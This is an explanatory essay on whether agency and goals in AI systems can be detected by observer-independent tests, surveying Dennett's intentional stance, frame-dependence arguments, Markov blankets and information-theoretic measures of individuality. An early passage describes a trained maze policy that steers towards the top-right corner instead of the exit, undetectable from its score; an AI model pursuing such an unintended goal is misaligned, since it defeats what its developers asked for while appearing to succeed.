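# Observer-independent criteria for detecting agency and goal-directedness in AI systems

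## What an observer-independent test of agency would be

An observer-independent criterion of agency is a test for whether a system is an agent, and perhaps for what its goals are. The result does not depend on how the person applying the test describes the system. Researchers have developed candidate tests based on information theory, dynamical systems and causation, but they have not agreed that such a test is possible.

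An agent, in the broadest usage, is a system that steers events towards some outcome, which is its goal. Chess programs and animals looking for food are both agents in this sense. An agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it turns what it has observed into actions. A utility function represents a candidate goal by assigning numerical scores to outcomes. For a system finding its way through a maze, the exit might score 1 and every other square 0. Researchers call the score reward when it arrives step by step. A utility function need not be a component of the system. Decision theorists have proved that if preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, they match a ranking by the expected value of some utility function. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) notes that this function is not unique, because several functions, related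 by simple transformations, produce the same ranking.

The practical interest comes from machine learning. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's policy line by line. They choose a scoring rule and a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until it scores well. Chai and Railton (2026) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that the models beneath today's AI agents learn from large amounts of data using generic algorithms, without pre-programmed rules. They add that humans still supply most of the end goals, as when a passenger names a destination or an engineer names a task. But a policy can steer towards something other than what people asked for. Suppose the exit was in the top right corner of every training maze. A policy that heads for exits would earn the same score as one that heads for the top right corner, so engineers could not tell from the score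 which one they had. They would want to find out before the system encountered a maze with its exit elsewhere.

There is no settled definition of agency to test against, and existing definitions disagree even about thermostats. A textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, quoted in Willison (2025), lists thermostats as agents, along with worms, companies and countries. Under the theory in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat does not meet the minimum for agency, because it compares the temperature with a setpoint but does not appraise whether the difference matters. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note that flames and hurricanes also show stable or recurrent behaviour. They argue that if agency is present wherever an observer can name a preferred state, the word no longer distinguishes norms that a system generates from functions that a user imposes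 on it.

Perhaps a test of agency should not have a single pass mark. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, planning, learning from feedback and acting without outside control, and treat each as a matter of degree. The essay *We are confused about agency* compares agency to biological life, which has many underlying principles, such as Darwinian evolution, but also many forms and mechanisms. A test could then return a profile instead of a yes or no, though it would still have to return the same profile whoever used it.

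### The intentional stance

Much of the debate starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to the thing's material make-up. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. In chess this usually narrows the many legal moves to a few likely ones. Dennett argues that if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of a thing's behaviour, that thing is a believer in the full sense.

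The strategy seems to work on everything, including Dennett's own example of a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett rules the lectern out because the strategy gives people no prediction they did not already have. This criterion depends on the observer, since whether a prediction is new depends on what the observer already knows. An engineer who understands a thermostat's wiring gains nothing by crediting it with beliefs. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would likewise gain nothing by crediting humans with beliefs, so agency might be a by-product of the observer's limits.

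Dennett replies that although anyone is free to adopt the stance, whether it succeeds is an objective matter. The Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares, but they would still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the idea more exact. Listing the dots in a picture of 900 black or white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture is a row of stripes with a few stray dots, a description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real when some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds that description.

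A pattern may exist objectively even though the choice between two good patterns rests with the observer. In the same paper, Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a third, Ella. They attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her, but both predict her behavior well over the long run and treat their failures as noise. They can still disagree about a matter of life and death, and Dennett holds that there need be no deeper fact that settles which of them has identified her real beliefs. For anyone asking what a trained network will do in an emergency, the choice between patterns matters more than whether a pattern exists.

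*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition, that talk of beliefs and desires must group together behaviours that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory cues, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that all these episodes share and other behaviour lacks. A plain thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so one mechanical explanation covers everything it does. This condition helps because a system can still count as an agent when an engineer understands how it works, but someone still has to decide what counts as a single mechanism.

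### Four meanings of "observer-independent"

Proposals for an objective test promise different things under the same name.

The most ambitious test would determine whether any given part of the world is an agent without requiring the observer to make any choices. It is hard to see how this could work, since even picking out the system means choosing its boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every verdict on agency depends on such choices.

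A more modest test still requires choices but fixes them by a rule, such as "use whatever scale gives the highest value of this measure", so the people applying it have no discretion. However, someone had to choose the rule, and a different one might reverse the verdict, so the test is only as good as the argument for its rule.

One can also require that a test's verdict stay the same under every redescription in a stated class. This invariance is the strict sense of "observer-independent." For example, water at 20 °C (68 °F) is warmer than water at 10 °C (50 °F) on both scales, but it is "twice as hot" only in Celsius, so that ratio depends on the choice of scale. The difficult part is deciding which redescriptions to include, since a test that is invariant only under renaming of the variables meets only a weak requirement. Invariance is also not sufficient, because the verdict "everything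 is an agent" survives any redescription.

The weakest claim of observer independence is that observers agree once they have settled their conventions. Dennett's example is the centre of population of the United States, the point with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south, and as many to the east as to the west. He stipulates that people in territorial waters count, orbiting astronauts do not, and each person's location is that of their navel. Everyone who follows these instructions arrives at the same point, but Dennett doubts that it is of value to any scientific theory. A measure of agency could likewise be repeatable without being scientifically useful.

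A verdict can be relative to a frame, meaning the set of choices behind it, without being subjective. It would be subjective if two people with the same frame and the same data could disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a man walks forward at 10 km/h inside a train moving at 40 km/h. His velocity is 10 km/h relative to the carriage and 50 km/h relative to the platform, and it has no value until someone names a frame. But anyone who measures from the platform gets 50 km/h, anyone can convert between the two figures by adding or subtracting 40, and the difference between the man's velocity and the train's is 10 km/h in both frames.

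A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. Velocity is an example, because there is a rule for converting its value between frames. Debs and Redhead (2007), in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, contend more broadly that physics depends on convention and may still represent reality objectively. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. Their objection currently has some force, because Abel and colleagues give neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a rule for converting between frames.

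### The choices behind a verdict

Six choices come up again and again in the proposed tests. The thermostat illustrates each of them.

| Choice | What it settles | For a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Which quantities describe the system | Room temperature and switch position, or the bend of a metal strip and the current in a wire |
| Boundary | What belongs to the system and what to its surroundings | The box on the wall, or the box together with the boiler |
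| Scale and time step | How finely to divide states and time | Tenths of a degree every second, or "warm" and "cold" every hour |
| Intervention distribution | How often each state comes up when an experimenter sets states by hand | Every temperature from 0 to 40 °C equally often, or mostly those that a heated house reaches |
| Class of candidate goals | Which goals are in the running | Target temperatures only, or also "do whatever the circuit diagram implies" |
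| Prior or description language | Which explanations count as likelier or simpler before any evidence | Whether "hold 20 °C" counts as shorter than a list of switchings |

These choices can change a verdict without anybody noticing. Kagan and colleagues sort systems into those without memory, those with memory but fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity. On their account, only systems in the third class can be agents. They give "classical on/off thermostats" as an example of a system without memory and "Bang Bang thermostats" as an example of one with it, although engineers use both names for the same kind of switch. Both classifications are defensible. A switch that turns on below 20 °C and off above it needs no memory. But many real thermostats leave a gap, turning on at 19 °C, say, and off at 21 °C. At 20 °C such a switch may be in either position, depending on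 what the temperature did earlier, so it has one bit of memory. Redrawing the system's boundary so that the switch position counts as an input removes that memory.

### Five test systems

Tests are easier to compare when they face the same small cases. Five will do.

1. A damped pendulum is a weight on a rod, with friction. Push it and it swings for a while, then comes to rest at the bottom.
2. A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is below 20 °C and off otherwise.
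3. An input-ignoring counter steps through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, whatever signals reach it.
4. A lookup table holds, for every square of one particular maze, the best next move towards the exit.
5. A planner holds a map of the same maze. At each square it searches the map for the shortest route and takes the first step.

A test wrongly classifies the pendulum as an agent if it counts any return to a resting point as the pursuit of a goal. Tests that respond to orderly internal activity, whether or not it has anything to do with the surroundings, make the same error with the counter. Whether the thermostat is an agent is disputed.

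The lookup table and the planner make the same move on every square, so they have the same policy. People disagree about whether a test should tell them apart. McGregor and colleagues study observable behaviour. For them, attributing a goal to a system means saying that its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that goal, and implies nothing about whether the system reasons about it. On that view, the two systems should get the same verdict. Kagan and colleagues disagree, arguing that behaviour can mislead about what happens inside a system and that a test based only on behaviour risks confusing mimicry with agency. Dennett's view is in between. He makes predictability the only criterion, but adds that when a versatile system is predictable, this severely constrains what can be inside it.

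The disagreement is partly about which inputs to count. The planner and the table behave the same on one fixed maze. If someone moves a wall and updates the planner's map, the planner finds a new route, while the table still gives the old one, which now runs into the wall. Whether this is a difference in behaviour depends on whether the map counts as an input or an internal part. A ten-by-ten maze has 180 places for an internal wall, and so 2^180 (about 10^54) possible layouts, too many to store in a table. A system that copes with any layout must therefore be computing something. Whether success across many environments forces a system to have agent-like parts is an open question, which researchers call the agent structure problem.

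### Entropy and mutual information

Many of the tests use two quantities from information theory, and a coin is enough to explain both. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the amount that one yes-or-no answer can settle. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, since there is nothing to find out. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten falls between them, at about 0.47 bits. The general formula multiplies the probability p of each outcome by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p and adds up the results:

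H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains, on average, once the other is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the next room and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the call and about 0.47 bits after it, so the call carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A call that was always accurate would carry 1 bit, and a random call would carry none. Mutual information is the same whichever variable is taken first, and a high value does not show that either variable causes the other.

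The mutual information between the counter's inputs and its outputs is 0, but between its present state and its next state it is 2 bits, the maximum, if all four states are equally likely. The result therefore depends on the choice of variables. The lookup table and the planner must score the same on any such measure that uses only squares and moves. The temperature and the thermostat's heater setting share 1 bit if the room is below 20 °C half the time, but about 0.47 bits if it is below 20 °C nine-tenths of the time, even though the thermostat is the same in both cases.

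## The argument that agency depends on a chosen frame

Abel and colleagues, a group of reinforcement learning researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame. They contend that a system meets each of four conditions for agency only relative to some prior commitment. The conditions come largely from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which lists three: an agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and act according to norms or goals. Abel and colleagues split the third condition into having a goal and adapting one's behaviour to pursue it.

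### The four premises

The first premise concerns individuality. Abel and colleagues hold that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, so someone has to decide, for example, whether "the thermostat" includes the boiler.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings moves itself, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball gets its energy from the ball and its operator. Whether the thermostat qualifies depends on which variables an observer includes in a causal model. If the only variables are room temperature and heater setting, the thermostat looks like a passive link between them. If the target temperature is also a variable, changing it changes the heater setting even when the room temperature stays the same, so the thermostat seems to contribute something of its own. Abel and colleagues rely here on a causal definition of agents by Zachary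 Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that its results depend on the chosen variables.

An observer can attribute a goal to anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing that, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A goal that scores all outcomes equally fits any behaviour. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of whether talk of goals is useful.

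The last condition is adaptivity. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its switching rule stays the same, so whether it is adaptive depends on whether adaptivity requires a change of rule.

Agency requires all four conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that it depends on a frame made up of a boundary, a set of causal variables, a standard for meaningful goals and a standard for adaptation. A thermostat is an agent in some frames and not in others.

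### Does a necessary choice have to be arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues qualify their premises with phrases such as "nearly all", "many" and "there exist cases", but they apply their conclusion to every measurement of any system's agency. A verdict depends on the frame only if the system meets all four conditions in one acceptable frame and fails at least one in another. Showing that each condition varies separately does not quite establish this, because the choice that satisfies one condition might rule out the choice that satisfies another.

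Whether the input-ignoring counter counts as adaptive depends on where we draw its boundary. Its outputs never respond to its inputs, so it fails any standard on which adapting means responding to inputs. But if we redraw the boundary so that the register holding the current number lies outside, the remaining device reads a number, such as 2, and returns the next one, so it responds to every input. Abel and colleagues grant that the boundary might differ in kind from the other three choices, since it determines which system the question is about. Someone who moves the boundary may therefore be judging a different system rather than revising the verdict on the original one.

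A choice can also be necessary without being arbitrary. Some choices, such as that between Celsius and Fahrenheit, are arbitrary but do not affect which of two rooms is warmer. Other choices change the answer and still have a right option. A doctor checking for a broken arm must choose which arm to X-ray, and the right one is the arm the patient says hurts. Abel and colleagues show that their definition of agency leaves the four commitments open. The claim that nothing else could settle them goes further, and their own discussion seems to leave room for doubt about it. They say it is unclear which principles for selecting frames are defensible, and they call for research that compares them.

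They could reply that any such principle is just one more commitment, which is how they treat a preference for simple goals. But then every scientific measurement would depend on a frame, because each relies on a definition that somebody adopted, and agency would depend on a frame only in the sense that mass does.

A rule that selects a single frame would defeat the conclusion, or at least its stronger reading, if the rule had good independent support. So would a law that relates verdicts across frames. Under such a law, agency would still be relative, as velocity is, but the differences between frames would not be arbitrary. The thermostat with a gap between its switching temperatures is a small example of what such a law might look like. Moving the boundary so that the switch position counts as an input removes one bit of memory from the system and adds one bit of input, so anyone who knows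 where the boundary lies can convert one description into the other.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave the formal work for later. A proof could strengthen their case considerably. It would define frames precisely, specify which ones are acceptable, and show that no reasonable requirement can justify choosing between two frames when only one of them classifies a given system as an agent.

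Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence turns agency into a property of perspective. That consequence is unwelcome, but they do not identify a false premise in the argument. Their objection still matters for some uses of the concept. They worry that people will assign moral responsibility to systems that merely behave like agents, and a judgement about agency that reverses when a modeller picks different variables would be a poor basis for blame.

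### Frames that come from the system itself

Barandiaran and colleagues had already noticed that an observer can draw a boundary anywhere. A table, pen, paper, computer and lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds the grouping useful. They therefore require an agent to define its own individuality, and propose what they call an objective criterion. A set of processes is an individual if each process depends on at least one other in the set and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down alone. A living cell qualifies because its chemical reactions build the membrane and the membrane keeps the reactions going. The cell's norms come from the same network, since some circumstances keep it going and others destroy it. Abel and colleagues based their premises on the paper's conditions for agency but left out this criterion, which is a candidate for the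 rule that would defeat their conclusion.

The criterion gives definite verdicts. A bacterium swimming towards food is an agent. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is not acting as an agent in the tremor, because the movement follows no norm of that person's own. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits, but the mother is the agent because she brings the warming about. All five test systems would probably fail. A thermostat's metal strip does not decay when someone removes it from the switch, and the planner's map can stay in memory without the search program. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, and they allow that patterns of neural activity or social habits might qualify. But the verdict that a maze-solving program is not an agent is little help in predicting where it will head next.

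An observer using this criterion must still decide what counts as a process and how soon it has to run down. Barandiaran and colleagues also expect one body to contain several overlapping systems of this kind, including its metabolism, immune system and nervous system, so the observer has to say which one a question is about.

They argue that the boundary cannot come from an observer, because the observer is also an agent, whose own boundary would require another observer, and so on without end. This regress is a problem for anyone who thinks observers create agency, but Abel and colleagues need not think so. A train has a velocity relative to the platform even when the platform is empty, and a system could likewise have agency relative to a frame that nobody has adopted.

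Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, also try to separate what belongs to the system from what the observer adds. They focus on coarse-graining, which means grouping many detailed states into fewer, larger ones. A cell's signalling network responds to some molecular differences and ignores others, so it groups molecules whether or not anyone is watching. A biologist modelling the cell may group them differently. In Horibe and Suzuki's account, an agent's own large-scale variables constrain its small-scale parts and guide them towards an anticipated state. They distinguish an internal gap, between what the system anticipates and what happens, from an external gap, between the system's own dynamics and the observer's "as-if" model of them.

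Horibe and Suzuki's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of losing oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual link between heat and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken the association. A fixed model of the original behaviour would not have predicted this. Horibe and Suzuki classify the bacterium as a minimal agent and a rolling stone as no agent at all. They also exclude deep-learning systems because engineers set the objectives, even though these systems have their own coarse-grained variables and use them to guide action.

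The external gap cannot support these verdicts alone, since it shrinks whenever the observer's model improves. Horibe and Suzuki recognise this and say that even if the model matched the system perfectly, it would matter how the system's dynamics arose. The verdict then seems to depend on the system's origin, and it is unclear what they should say about an exact copy of a bacterium that engineers had built to a specification. An observer must also still judge which groupings are the system's own. Horibe and Suzuki deny agency to the Watt governor, a mechanical speed regulator for steam engines, because it works by direct physical coupling and does not compress information. A thermostat is also physically coupled to the room, but its switch sorts every temperature into two groups, "below 20 °C" and "not below". They concede that the information-theoretic measures they would use "remain external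 evaluations".

### Patterns in the data

Dennett looks for objectivity in the data, regardless of what produced it. Suppose someone takes the striped picture of 900 dots, splits its bits into groups of four and writes each group as a single symbol. The stripes are ten dots wide, so the groups don't line up with them and the result looks random to most people. The data still has a short description, so by Dennett's criterion the pattern still exists, and the choice of format affects only which patterns people notice.

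Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell ends up on if it has exactly three "on" neighbours, stays as it is if it has exactly two, and ends up off otherwise. An arrangement of roughly 10 trillion cells could work as a general-purpose computer that plays chess. Someone who applied the rule to every cell would predict the grid perfectly but would need an enormous amount of computation. Someone who recognised the chess program could predict its next move by looking for a good one, with a small risk of error. An observer who took the program to be playing draughts would presumably do much worse. So the choice of frame matters, and observers can find out which frames work.

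Several frames may still work. Dennett imagines one gambler who treats a picture as stripes with a lot of noise, and another who has found some regularity in the noise. The second predicts better with more effort, but both make money. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. If the comparison held, there would be a conversion law of the kind that Abel and colleagues lack. Dennett rejects it because rival interpretations can predict different behaviour, whereas 32 °F and 0 °C are the same temperature.

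A real pattern may also not settle whether a goal is present. Recording a thermostat's switch position every minute for a day produces 1,440 bits. Anyone with the temperature record could replace those bits with "on below 20 °C" or with "it wants the room to be at least 20 °C and believes that the heater will warm it". Both descriptions capture the same pattern, but only the second mentions a goal.

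### The older dispute about computation

Philosophers had a similar argument about whether computation depends on the observer. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains how this works for automata without inputs. For example, a rock can implement an automaton that alternates between states A and B from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we label all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and the rest "B", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. Similar labelling would match it to any other automaton without inputs.

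Chalmers replies that a real implementation must do more than match a single run. It would also have moved through the right states if it had started in a different state or if conditions had been different. With slightly different weather, the rock might have entered states that have no label.

Chalmers revises this reply because the stricter test is too easy to pass. Any object with a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays where someone puts it) passes for every automaton without inputs. Inputs make the test harder, but not hard enough. If a machine that always outputs zero has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. Chalmers therefore requires the automaton's state to have separate parts that can vary independently, each corresponding to its own region of the object. An object could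 still get around this requirement if every part recorded the contents of all the others, but with three parts the records would be about 5 × 10^47 times longer after 100 steps than at the start.

Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result that covers a finite stretch of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a stricter account that Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2024. On their account, a physical state must reveal exactly as much about the future of the computation as the abstract state it stands for. A rock warming in the sun fails because its temperature shows how far through the sequence it is, which is more than the abstract state "A" or "B" reveals.

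Chalmers requires a description to hold even in circumstances that did not arise, and the same requirement applies to agency. Suppose a fault has jammed a heater at a steady output that happens to keep the room at 20 °C on a mild day. The temperature record might look like one produced by a thermostat, but on a frosty day the room would go cold and the heater's output would not change. That is good evidence that the heater was not regulating the temperature.

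The demand for separate parts also applies here, at least for people who want to distinguish the planner from the lookup table. Unlike the table, the planner's map has a part for each wall, which someone could change without touching the search program. The parts can be hard to identify because, as Chalmers notes, a computer may store the same item in different places at different times.

The standard of comparison does not carry over to goals. An automaton comes with a complete table of transitions to check the object against, but there is no agreed table for "has a goal". The counterfactual demand excludes goals that fit only one run, but it does not exclude "do whatever gravity dictates", which is true of a rock on every hill.

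Chalmers accepts that computation is observer-relative in a weak sense, because most objects implement several automata and an observer chooses which to discuss. Each description is still true or false regardless of the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly holds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. If two interpretations were exactly right in all circumstances, they would predict the same behaviour and differ only as temperature scales do, which is Davidson's comparison. Dennett's rival interpreters can predict different behaviour only because each tolerates some errors, and any description of a real system in terms of goals will probably have to tolerate some too.

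## Finding the boundary of a system from its statistics

Before anyone can interpret a system as an agent, they have to say where it ends. Several researchers have tried to calculate this boundary from data on how the parts of a world vary together, before considering goals. If this worked, the boundary would no longer be one of the choices that Abel and colleagues say an observer has to make.

### Markov blankets

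A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Anyone who knows the values of the blanket variables learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. In symbols:

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

The bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the mutual information that inside and outside still share once someone knows the blanket.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for networks in which arrows link each variable to the ones it influences. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates such a network with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and the neighbours phone the owner when they hear it. The blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge.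 An owner who knew about all four would learn nothing more about movement from a phone call. The surge belongs in the blanket because it is another possible cause of the alarm, so if the alarm rang without a surge, something probably moved.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use Markov blankets to mark the physical boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the surroundings.

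The main criticism of this as a test for agents is that far too many things have a blanket. In Pearl's networks, every variable has one, made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. "Power surge" has a blanket just as "movement" does. In a row of falling dominoes, the two dominoes at the ends of any stretch shield those between them from the rest of the row. If nothing reads the output of the input-ignoring counter, its state is independent of everything outside even without a blanket.

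The condition can also fail for a system with an obvious inside. Suppose the maze varies and someone loads an accurate map into the planner each time. The planner's current square is its sensory state and its move is its active state, but the map contains information about distant walls that the square and the move don't. The inside and outside therefore share information even given the blanket, and a better map increases the amount they share.

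Bruineberg and colleagues accept blankets as a tool for statistical inference (their "Pearl blankets") but dispute the further claim that a blanket in a model corresponds to a real boundary in the world (their "Friston blankets"). Researchers have applied blankets to societies and the climate, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that claims about real boundaries need philosophical premises that do not follow from the mathematics. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between the two readings. Neither position gives a rule for identifying which blankets belong to agents.

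### Searching raw data

A procedure called unsupervised agent discovery looks for agents in recordings of many unlabelled variables. It discards the inactive variables and groups the rest into clusters with high mutual information. It then tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables given which the inside and outside are statistically independent. Real boundaries are imperfect, so the test allows a small amount of leftover dependence between the two, set by the user. If the clusters fail, the procedure tries again with fewer of them. Finally, it labels each variable in a cluster as an input, an output or internal.

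The developer tested the method on a simulation in which several simple controllers shared an environment. Controllers that competed for resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into a single "agent". The method also tended to mislabel variables that rarely changed, so the developer rewrote the controllers to change state more often, which makes the simulation an easier test than real data would be. Systems that behaved identically also merged, so several separate solar panels, for example, were labeled as one agent.

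Solar panels share information because the same sun drives all of them, although none of them affects another. Shading one panel would show that they are separate. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) builds a theory on this kind of experiment. Two exact copies of an object have the same contents, so no measure of their contents can tell them apart, but changing one copy alters its own future and not the other's. The theory covers cellular automata, such as the Game of Life. Roughly, an object persists if its contents at each step and the next determine each other to within k bits, and if changes made to it earlier can be recovered from it later. Doubrovinski proves that two systems can run identically and still contain different individuals, so a recording of a system, however long, cannot always settle where the boundaries are.

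A researcher must either choose k or report how the results change as it varies, and Doubrovinski does the latter. Under a rule that sets each cell by whether an odd or even number of its neighbours are on, a square object q cells wide splits into four individuals by step q, and the split persists over a range of k of order q². The results are also invariant, in the strict sense, under any computable relabelling that preserves the cells and the ways of intervening on them, though someone must still decide what the cells are.

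### What predicts the next state

Biologists also want a test of individuality, because some organisms are hard to classify. Most worker ants never reproduce, yet the colony persists, and a virus can copy itself only with the machinery of a host cell. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is whatever carries information about itself from the past into the future.

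Let S be the present state of a candidate system, E the present state of its environment, and S′ the system's next state. Together, S and E provide a certain amount of information about S′. Krakauer and colleagues divide this total between the system and the environment, and there are two ways to do it:

I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)

I(S, E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E)

The top line attributes everything S predicts to the system, and whatever E adds to the environment. The bottom line starts with the environment instead, so only what S adds to E's prediction is attributed to the system.

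Suppose S and E are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives the credit in bits under three rules for the next state.

| Rule for S′ | System counted first | Environment counted first |
|---|---|---|
| Copy S | System 1, environment 0 | System 1, environment 0 |
| Copy E | System 0, environment 1 | System 0, environment 1 |
| Exclusive-or: 1 if exactly one of S and E is 1 | System 0, environment 1 | System 1, environment 0 |

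The two methods give the same result for copying. Under the exclusive-or rule, knowing only S or only E leaves S′ at fifty-fifty, but knowing both determines it. Whichever source comes second therefore gets credit for the whole bit, although there is no fact about which one supplied it.

Krakauer and colleagues treat the two kinds of credit as two kinds of individuality. They call I(S; S′) organismal and I(S; S′ | E) colonial, because they expect the second to be high for microbes that regulate themselves through constant exchange with their surroundings. They also divide the information more finely into four parts: information found only in the system, only in the environment, in both, or only in the combination of the two. The exclusive-or bit is entirely of the last kind. This finer division removes the need to count one source before the other, but Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge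 that the choice of how to calculate the four parts "remains disputed".

The two scores can differ greatly for a thermostat. Let S be the switch position, E the room temperature and the time step one second, and suppose the heater is on half the time. Temperature changes slowly, so the present position almost always matches the next one, and the organismal score is close to 1 bit. But the temperature alone determines the next position, so the colonial score is 0. If we take readings a week apart, the organismal score may fall to almost 0. Krakauer and colleagues agree that the time scale matters and hope that the search for individuals will help determine it.

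In *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, Bourrat objects that these measures detect association, not causation. The thermostat also illustrates this problem. Its switch position predicts the next position without causing it, since both follow the temperature. Bourrat derives a causal version of the measure to correct this.

The counter's 2 bits contribute fully to both kinds of individuality. Krakauer and colleagues say that a system completely insensitive to its environment is not adaptive in any real sense, so they do not consider a high score sufficient on its own.

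A more basic problem with using these measures to find boundaries is that they never fall when the system grows. Two unconnected counters together score 4 bits, more than either scores alone, and the entire world scores highest. Krakauer and colleagues say that a precise boundary would require a penalty on size, but they do not specify one. Checking every possible boundary would also be impossible for large systems. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 variables.

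*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule for groups of species. A group is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. This rule needs a score that can fall when something is added. Dividing the organismal score by the system's entropy is one option, but two unconnected counters would then score the same as one, because the pair and each counter alone predict their own futures perfectly.

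### Patterns whose parts belong together

The counters suggest that a boundary test should also check whether the parts are related to each other. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, add that the boundary should depend on which history occurs. Krakauer's measures average over every possible history, so a variable that belongs to the individual at a given time in one history belongs to it at that time in all of them. But a bacterium could swim left or right, and it would occupy different places in each case.

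They look instead at patterns, meaning particular values of particular variables at particular times. To test a pattern, they cut it into parts and compare the probability of the whole with the probability it would have if the parts were independent:

log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ]

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) defines a pattern's complete local integration as the lowest value across all possible cuts. The pattern counts as an entity if this value is positive. The idea is that every part makes every other part more probable.

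A fair bit that copies itself shows the pattern "1 now and 1 next" with probability 1/2. If the two parts were independent, the probability would be 1/4, so the score is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With two unconnected bits of this kind, the pattern in which both stay at 1 has probability 1/4. Cutting this pattern into four separate values gives 1/16, for a score of 2 bits, but cutting it between the two bits gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, for a score of 0. The lowest score is 0, so the pair is not an entity, as one would hope.

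In the exclusive-or case, by contrast, the entity includes the environment's bit. Any pattern of S, E and S′ that the rule allows has probability 1/4, and however the pattern is divided, the probabilities of its parts multiply to 1/8, so complete local integration is 1 bit. Neither S nor E alone makes S′ more probable, but any two of the three bits determine the third. Including E in the entity removes the need to divide credit between the system and its environment, but only because the boundary has moved outwards.

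Biehl and colleagues tested the idea on a 4-by-4 Game of Life grid whose edges wrap around. In a history with a moving pattern, they searched all patterns that covered 14 cells at each of three time steps, and the best scored 54.4. When they shifted the starting grid down one cell, the pattern on the original cells scored 39.8, while the same pattern one cell lower still scored 54.4 because the grid is symmetric. They scored patterns only by dividing them into single cells, which cannot distinguish one entity from two unconnected ones. They call their results inconclusive on whether the score tracks structures that matter for agents.

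The scores depend on how likely each starting state is, and Biehl and colleagues made all starting grids equally likely. A realistic distribution could produce different entities.

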